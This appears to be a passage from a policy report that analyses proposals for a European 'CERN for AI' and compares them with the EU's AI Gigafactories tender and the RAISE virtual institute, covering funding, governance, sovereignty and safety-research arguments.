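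Companies do not neglect all safety research, however. One of CFG's suggestions is mechanistic interpretability, and its example of that work comes from Anthropic, which altered a version of Claude so that it steered every conversation towards the Golden Gate Bridge. CFG's claim is more convincing for approaches that are further from a product, such as mathematical proofs of safety. Brundage also notes that interpretability researchers outside the companies have to use open models that are somewhat behind the best. A public laboratory could give them a better model to study by training one itself or by arranging secure access to a company's.

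If the laboratory trained its own models, it might end up as one more competitor. One campaigner for binding international limits on AI calls the idea a distraction for this reason. This critic thinks the politically realistic version is a new laboratory two or three generations behind the leaders, which would do little for safety. A laboratory that far behind would put little pressure on the leaders to hurry, so the fear of a faster race applies mainly to a laboratory that succeeds. But a lagging laboratory could still spread dangerous capabilities if it published its models, and it would use up money and political attention.

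The campaigner would prefer a pause in frontier development and an international treaty with "red lines" that no developer may cross. An inspection body would follow, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which sets nuclear safety standards and carries out inspections. The campaigner argues that agreement should come before the institution because enforcement and political will are lacking, not research. The IAEA, however, was founded in 1957, eleven years before the Non-Proliferation Treaty that it now helps to enforce.

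Better algorithms also make inspection harder. Inspectors could look for large concentrations of chips, but a rule that covers only training runs above 10²⁶ operations would miss most of this year's Claude models. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that such a threshold can miss capable models, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Anthropic now recommends a threshold of 10²⁵ operations for large developers and wants regulators to consider what models can do. Radar Digital reports that the company has also proposed giving independent evaluators access to laboratories' internal processes. Those evaluators would need to understand frontier models very well, and a public research laboratory could train them. Supporters of an inspection body may therefore also have a use for a modest CERN for AI.

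Brundage's merged project also responds to the worry about racing. It would first make its chips and data centres extremely secure, then work on safety and agree on rules for building more powerful models, and only then pool its members' resources to build them. It could start small, with one company committing 1 percent of its computing power, another matching it, and the first then raising its share to 3 percent. The United States would take part early and ideally lead, with "some kind of partnership" for the EU.

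The campaigner would support a merger combined with a pause, but does not believe the heads of the leading companies would agree to this. Brundage admits that the project could concentrate power dangerously, and suggests that randomly chosen citizens might make some of the decisions. He also admits that it could become a huge, ineffective bureaucracy, and wants a plan for winding it down if that happens. None of this supports a separate European laboratory, which might have to join the merger or stop competing with it.

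### Whether Europe needs its own frontier models

Hoos and Irgens argue that dependence on a few foreign companies undermines Europe's sovereignty "economically, culturally and geopolitically", and that this dependence affects public services as well as businesses. CFG adds that Europe needs advanced AI for security, including protection against cyberattacks. CFG advises against renting chips from foreign cloud companies because that would create another dependence.

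In 2025, Ursula von der Leyen called European AI "essential to Europe's future independence". But in her State of the Union speech on 16 September 2026, she said Europe does not have to develop frontier technology "to be the ones who draw the greatest value from it". Soares and Jahangir (2026), in *What Von der Leyen’s State of the Union Means for Europe’s Tech*, call this a major shift. The initiatives in the European Commission's *State of the Union 2026* (2026) are consistent with it. They include industrial AI for sectors such as health, transport and manufacturing, and a meeting with the main frontier laboratories about how Europe can support their efforts to "pace the frontier". Supporting those efforts would be hard to reconcile with building a European laboratory that tried to catch up as fast as possible.

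Von der Leyen's position makes economic sense as long as foreign companies keep selling their best models to Europeans on reasonable terms, since a hospital can benefit from a model it does not own. But Europe still depends on those companies. Giorgos Verdi of the Open Markets Institute told Soares and Jahangir that the EU had failed to reduce this dependence in practice, despite taking digital sovereignty more seriously.

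Nicole Lemke, a researcher at the policy institute interface, accepts that Europe need not win the race to build the largest systems. But she argues that it still needs "enough technical depth in models and hardware", because people who work on advanced models get better at both building and evaluating them. Skill in evaluation matters for von der Leyen's plans, which include work on model evaluation with countries such as Canada and the United Kingdom.

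Lemke's argument supports training capable models in Europe, even if they are not the world's best. Juijn and colleagues warn that second-best models may find hardly any users in a market where the winner takes most of the business. That would be fatal for a company, but a government that wants insurance against losing access to foreign models can accept it, provided that the model is good enough for essential services and the staff know how to improve it. The case for technical depth is therefore much stronger than the case for frontier models.

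### What each proposal needs

Several of the premises are independent of one another. High costs are a reason to pool money, but they do not show that the laboratory should be public or on one site. Europeans could want their own frontier models even if CERN were a poor example for AI research to follow. Someone who cares only about safety could support public research without caring which continent builds the best models.

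| Version | What has to be true | What it can do without |
|---|---|---|
| A European laboratory at the frontier | Leading costs too much for one country, Europe needs to lead, and a public body can compete with companies | Neglect of safety research by companies |
| CFG's laboratory for trustworthy AI | Companies neglect promising approaches, and testing them takes large shared machines | Victory over American companies at their own methods |
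| A distributed institute for science | Researchers lack computing power and support that countries can provide more cheaply together | A single site and European frontier models |
| Brundage's merged project | Rivalry makes AI less safe, and companies and governments will agree to combine | European sovereignty |
| An inspection body | Governments will accept binding limits, and inspectors can detect violations | A new laboratory that trains large models |

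The European frontier laboratory would require the most, including a budget that grows well beyond CFG's figure. The distributed institute is the easiest to justify, because it needs neither to keep secrets nor to outperform the companies. CFG's laboratory falls between the two. The case for it is good if most of the money goes to neglected research, and gets weaker as more is spent on large general-purpose models.

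## What the Gigafactories and RAISE took from the proposals

### From a research council to computing centres

CERN entered the Commission's plans as a model for organising research. In July 2024, Ursula von der Leyen's programme for a second term as Commission president included a proposal for a European AI Research Council, which would pool resources as CERN does. Two months later, Reddel and Pataki wrote in *Why the Commission must think bigger on CERN for AI* that members of her new team had the job of making the idea a reality, but that it still lacked detailed recommendations.

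By February 2025 the CERN comparison had moved to the AI Gigafactories. At a summit in Paris, von der Leyen announced a €20 billion fund for four of them, each with about 100,000 advanced chips. "We want to replicate the success story of the CERN laboratory," she said in *Speech by President von der Leyen at the Artificial Intelligence Action Summit*. She said CERN had brought the best minds together around the largest accelerator, and that researchers, entrepreneurs and investors would join forces around these computers. The European Commission's accompanying announcement, *EU launches InvestAI initiative to mobilise €200 billion of investment* (2025), describes a public-private partnership "akin to a CERN for AI". It covers the European AI Research Council in a separate item that doesn't mention CERN.

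The AI Continent Action Plan of April 2025 raised the number of Gigafactories to as many as five. EuroHPC then invited non-binding expressions of interest and received 76, for 60 sites in 16 countries. National governments approved the necessary change to EuroHPC's founding law on 9 December 2025, according to Agence Europe's *EU Council gives go-ahead for first artificial intelligence 'gigafactories'*. The change became Regulation 2026/150 the following month. On 30 July 2026, EuroHPC opened a tender for up to seven sites.

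EuroHPC moved the deadline for bids from 12 November to 3 December after receiving none, according to Economía Digital's *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA* (2026). The lack of bids is weak evidence of low demand, because bidders for contracts this large rarely file three weeks early. On 5 November, EuroHPC extended the deadline again, to 4 February 2027, but only for the medium-sized sites. EuroHPC's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026) explains that governments needed more time to finish their national budget procedures and commit their share of the money.

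Five countries are taking part in the competition for up to three large sites: Germany, Greece, Italy, Portugal and Spain, according to Agence Europe. Some will have to share a site or go without. Spain's candidate is Móra la Nova in Catalonia, where the regional government approved the sale of more than 132,000 square metres of land for the project, according to Segre's *Aprovada la venda del sòl per a la gigafactoria d'IA* (2026). Two weeks before the deadline, Economía Digital's *Bruselas endurece las reglas de las gigafactorías de IA* (2026) reported that the Commission was demanding more powerful chips, which pushed bidders towards Nvidia's most expensive models. Nokia, Telia and three other companies have formed a Nordic-Baltic consortium, according to Stan's *Five firms team up to bid for a Nordic-Baltic AI gigafactory* (2026).

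### How the public money works

Under Regulation 2026/150, the EU and participating states can either help pay for the computers or promise to buy computing time once a site is running. EuroHPC chose the second option, so private consortia have to raise the money, build the sites and run them. Public payments start when a site opens, at most 18 months after the contract is signed, and continue for five years.

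EuroHPC's *Tender Specifications* (2026) set out two sizes of site and measure computing power in H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the performance of one Nvidia H100, a chip from 2022.

| | Medium site (four planned) | Large site (three planned) |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum size, first phase | 25,000 H100-equivalents | 40,000 |
| Minimum size, second phase | 75,000 | 100,000 |
| EU purchases, first phase | €100 million | €200 million |
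| EU purchases, second phase | Up to €400 million | Up to €800 million |

EU purchases also cannot exceed 17 percent of the cost of a site's computing infrastructure, which excludes the building and running costs. Participating states must at least match the EU's spending.

Suppose a consortium builds a large site and spends €1 billion on computing infrastructure in the first phase. Seventeen percent of that is €170 million, which is less than the €200 million in the table, so the EU buys €170 million of computing time. The states buy at least as much, for a total of at least €340 million, or €68 million a year. The consortium still has to find the whole €1 billion and the money for the building in advance, and earn back the rest from other customers.

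How much computing the public gets depends on the price. At an assumed €2 an hour per H100-equivalent, €340 million would buy 170 million hours. A site with 40,000 H100-equivalents provides about 1.75 billion hours over five years, so the public share would be just under a tenth. It could be smaller, because 40 percent of the time bought at large sites in the first phase is for ready-to-use AI services, which presumably cost more per hour than plain computing.

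McNeil (2026), in *EU lays out $11.4 billion for 7 AI gigafactories*, reports that the Commission is offering €10 billion of public money and hopes to attract €20 billion from private investors, for a total of €30 billion. Half of the public money would come from the EU, but it has committed only €1 billion so far. The other €4 billion depends on the 2028–2034 budget, which governments are still negotiating. If every site gets its full first-phase amount, the firm EU money and the matching national money come to €2 billion. At €2 an hour for each H100-equivalent, that would pay to run about 23,000 of them continuously for five years, shared by European researchers, small companies and public bodies across seven sites. This is roughly the capacity of JUPITER, the most powerful of the existing AI Factories, which has about 24,000.

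### Foreign cloud companies as customers

Because public buyers take perhaps a tenth of the capacity, a consortium needs large private customers. EuroHPC lets it sign up hyperscalers, the few mostly American companies that dominate cloud computing, as anchor customers. They can run their part of the site themselves and sell services from it, and those services are exempt from the tender's general rules on European sovereignty.

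Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU's AI Gigafactories* (2026) points out that the companies with enough demand to make a Gigafactory profitable probably include those whose dominance the Gigafactories are supposed to reduce. Amazon, Microsoft and Google already lease much of the new data centre space in Europe, because their contracts give operators a faster return. Open Future, a think tank that works on public digital infrastructure, also questions the assumption that European companies and researchers will need computing on this scale. If they do not, the hyperscalers may remain the main customers.

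EuroHPC admits hyperscalers because they can help a site open on time and cover its costs in the early years, but it sets conditions. A company or public body under European control must lead each consortium, and staff based in Europe must run the core systems. Each site must screen its end users, including those who come through a hyperscaler. Consortia must also present a timetable for widening their customer base and must be running a European-controlled software system within four years of opening.

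These safeguards protect European control of the building and its core systems better than they protect European users. A hospital that bought an AI service from an American company inside a Gigafactory would still depend on that company. In a report to the European Parliament in June, a month before the tender, the Commission warned that reliance on large cloud providers exposes data to access by foreign governments and could interrupt services, according to McNeil. The chips will also be foreign, at least at first. The Commission has signed letters of intent with AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm to secure the supply, according to the Digital Skills and Jobs Platform's *EU AI Gigafactories call open until 12 November*.

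### RAISE

RAISE, the Resource for AI Science in Europe, is closer to what von der Leyen proposed in 2024. In June 2025 a group of intergovernmental research organisations, including CERN, published *A European strategy for AI in science* (EMBL, 2025), which treated RAISE as a step towards the European AI Research Council. The organisations offered their own governance models and networks as a foundation for it.

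The Commission's October 2025 strategy for AI in science made RAISE a "virtual" institute. RAISE has no laboratory, so its scientists work for their own universities and institutes. It supports doctoral training and networks of existing institutions, with one strand for the use of AI in other sciences and another for research on AI itself. A pilot began in November 2025 with €107 million from Horizon Europe, the EU's research programme. That sum would pay the 3,000 staff in CFG's design for less than a month. The Commission also earmarked €600 million for scientists' access to computing power.

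CFG wanted much more from RAISE. In *RAISE the bar*, a submission to the Commission, CFG argued that the Gigafactories would give Europe the hardware and that RAISE should supply the people. Much as in CFG's blueprint, RAISE should have a central talent hub and ambitious research programmes, and should be independent of the Commission, perhaps as a Joint Undertaking. Together, the two schemes would then have come fairly close to CFG's CERN for AI, although under separate management.

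CFG welcomed the fundamental research on safety, robustness and trustworthiness in the Commission's design. But CFG's *The RAISE trilemma* concluded that RAISE, as designed, could not make real progress on all its goals, and that the EU had to choose between three options. One was to concentrate on helping academic researchers, who have far less computing power than companies. The virtual institute and its grants suit that option best. A large programme to build trustworthy AI would need more money and a different kind of institution.

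### Compared with CERN

Hoos and Irgens's six attributes give a reasonably clear test.

| CERN's attribute | Gigafactories | RAISE |
|---|---|---|
| Founding treaty | No. An EU regulation and contracts of six and a half years | No. A Commission programme |
| Independence and public money only | No. Private consortia finance and run the sites | Public money, but no independence from the Commission |
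| Council with a political and a scientific delegate from each state | No. EuroHPC's board picks the winners, and a public body oversees each site | No |
| Large, long-term funding | Large, but mostly private or conditional | Small so far |
| One physical site | No. Up to seven projects, some possibly split between countries | No. A virtual institute |
| Scientists who visit and return home | Outside users, but no visiting research staff | Partly, through networks and doctoral training |

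Neither scheme fully has any of the six. The contracts are a particular weakness, because once they end, a Gigafactory's public customers have no obligation to buy anything. A public research team also cannot count on having a whole site for a large training run. The consortium must serve its commercial customers too, so it only has to provide a single block of computing power for such work "on a best-efforts basis".

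The schemes do better against the four things the proposals asked for. The Gigafactories come closest to meeting the demand for shared computing power, which they would provide on a scale that no European public body has today. They offer researchers computing time and technical support, but no place to work together. They must follow EU law and sell tools for checking that AI systems comply with it, which is useful but is not research on trustworthy AI. RAISE funds some of that research. On governance, public authorities can block changes of ownership and some agreements with foreign users, but they do not set a research agenda.

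The tender requires less computing power from the seven sites combined than CFG wanted for its laboratory, even though the sites' announced total of 700,000 chips (100,000 each) exceeds CFG's 400,000. CFG's chips were newer than the H100 and each performs about 2.5 times as many operations a second, so its laboratory would have had about a million H100-equivalents. The seven sites would together have to reach at least 220,000 H100-equivalents in the first phase and 600,000 in the second, or 22 and 60 percent of CFG's total.

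The Gigafactories could still end up larger than CFG's design. EuroHPC sets no upper limit, and normally expects the finished sites to support at least 930 megawatts of computing equipment together, about twice the power CFG budgeted for. If consortia filled this capacity with recent chips, they would comfortably exceed the computing power of CFG's design. But the Gigafactories would be separate businesses with their own customers, whereas CFG wanted one laboratory whose campuses could all work on the same research programme.

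### Playing with words

In February 2026, Hoos and Irgens argued in *The European Commission is playing with words* that the Commission's initiatives "fall far short of what is needed". According to a summary by CESAER, their main objection was that Europe needs talent, infrastructure and long-term public commitment in one research centre, which spreading investment in computing around the continent does not provide. They also did not want the Commission to dilute or repackage the idea.

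The Gigafactories are a weak match for CERN as an institution. Von der Leyen said in Paris that CERN "allows the best and the brightest minds in the world to work together", but the tender does not create a common research programme. The comparison is better for the shared equipment, as it is with the AI Factories, and would be stronger if public users had priority on the machines.

Other experts were more welcoming when the plan came out in February 2025. Nebojša Nakićenović, deputy chair of the Commission's scientific advisers, called it "a great initiative" in Research Professional News and considered it consistent with the advisers' recommendation of a distributed institute. That was a fair first reaction, because the announcement promised access for "all our scientists". The tender issued 17 months later is harder to reconcile with the advisers' proposal to reserve the institute's facilities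 for publicly funded universities and non-profit institutes. RAISE fits the advice better because it is distributed, serves many sciences and has no single flagship goal.

### How much the proposals influenced policy

The wording is the most obvious evidence of influence. CLAIRE had been campaigning for six years when von der Leyen made the comparison in 2024, and Hoos and Irgens had repeated the demand in *Europe needs a CERN for artificial intelligence* in October 2023, in direct response to one of her speeches. In 2020 the Commission had proposed a "lighthouse centre" for AI that would attract the best talent, which Hoos called a step towards a CERN for AI, according to Times Higher Education's *Scientists split as Europe paves way for 'Cern of AI'*. The Commission did not go on to build a single centre, so it had already adopted the campaigners' language without their institution once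 before.

CFG's first report, published in September 2024, opens with von der Leyen's promise of a research council, so it cannot have inspired that promise. It could have influenced the Gigafactories, which were announced in February 2025. CFG had asked for a few very large computing sites and €30–35 billion, and the Gigafactories are also a few very large sites, with a headline cost of €30 billion. The similar totals are probably a coincidence, because the February announcement put the fund at €20 billion and the later €30 billion figure relies on private investors for two thirds of the money.

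Most of the documented contacts were with the European Parliament. Rüland found that CLAIRE's founders had won over several of its members, and CFG's blueprint thanks one MEP, Eva Maydell, for comments or other input. Parliament could help spread the idea, but it had only a consultative role in the law on the Gigafactories. The scientific advisers had a more direct route to the Commission, which had asked for their advice. Their proposal is therefore the most likely to have shaped RAISE, although the resemblance alone does not prove that it did.

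Existing policy explains the Gigafactories better than any of the proposals does. The Commission launched the AI Factories in January 2024, six months before von der Leyen promised a research council. EuroHPC's 2025 presentation describes the Gigafactories as "building on the concept of AI Factories", and the tender defines their minimum size as three to four times that of the largest AI Factory. The same organisation runs both schemes. Officials could have arrived at this design by enlarging the existing programme, without any influence from CLAIRE.

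Mario Draghi, the former Italian prime minister, warned in September 2024 that Europe risked total dependence on AI models developed abroad. In January 2025, three weeks before the Paris summit, OpenAI and its partners announced Stargate, a plan to invest $500 billion in American data centres. The warning and the announcement help to explain why the Commission wanted something much larger than an AI Factory, and wanted it quickly, but not why it chose CERN as the comparison.

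The campaigners probably supplied that comparison, and they helped make a large European AI project sound reasonable to politicians. Their influence on the design of the Gigafactories is much harder to find. The Commission left out the features that set their proposals apart from ordinary computing policy, such as a research hub, scientists on the staff and an independent governing body.
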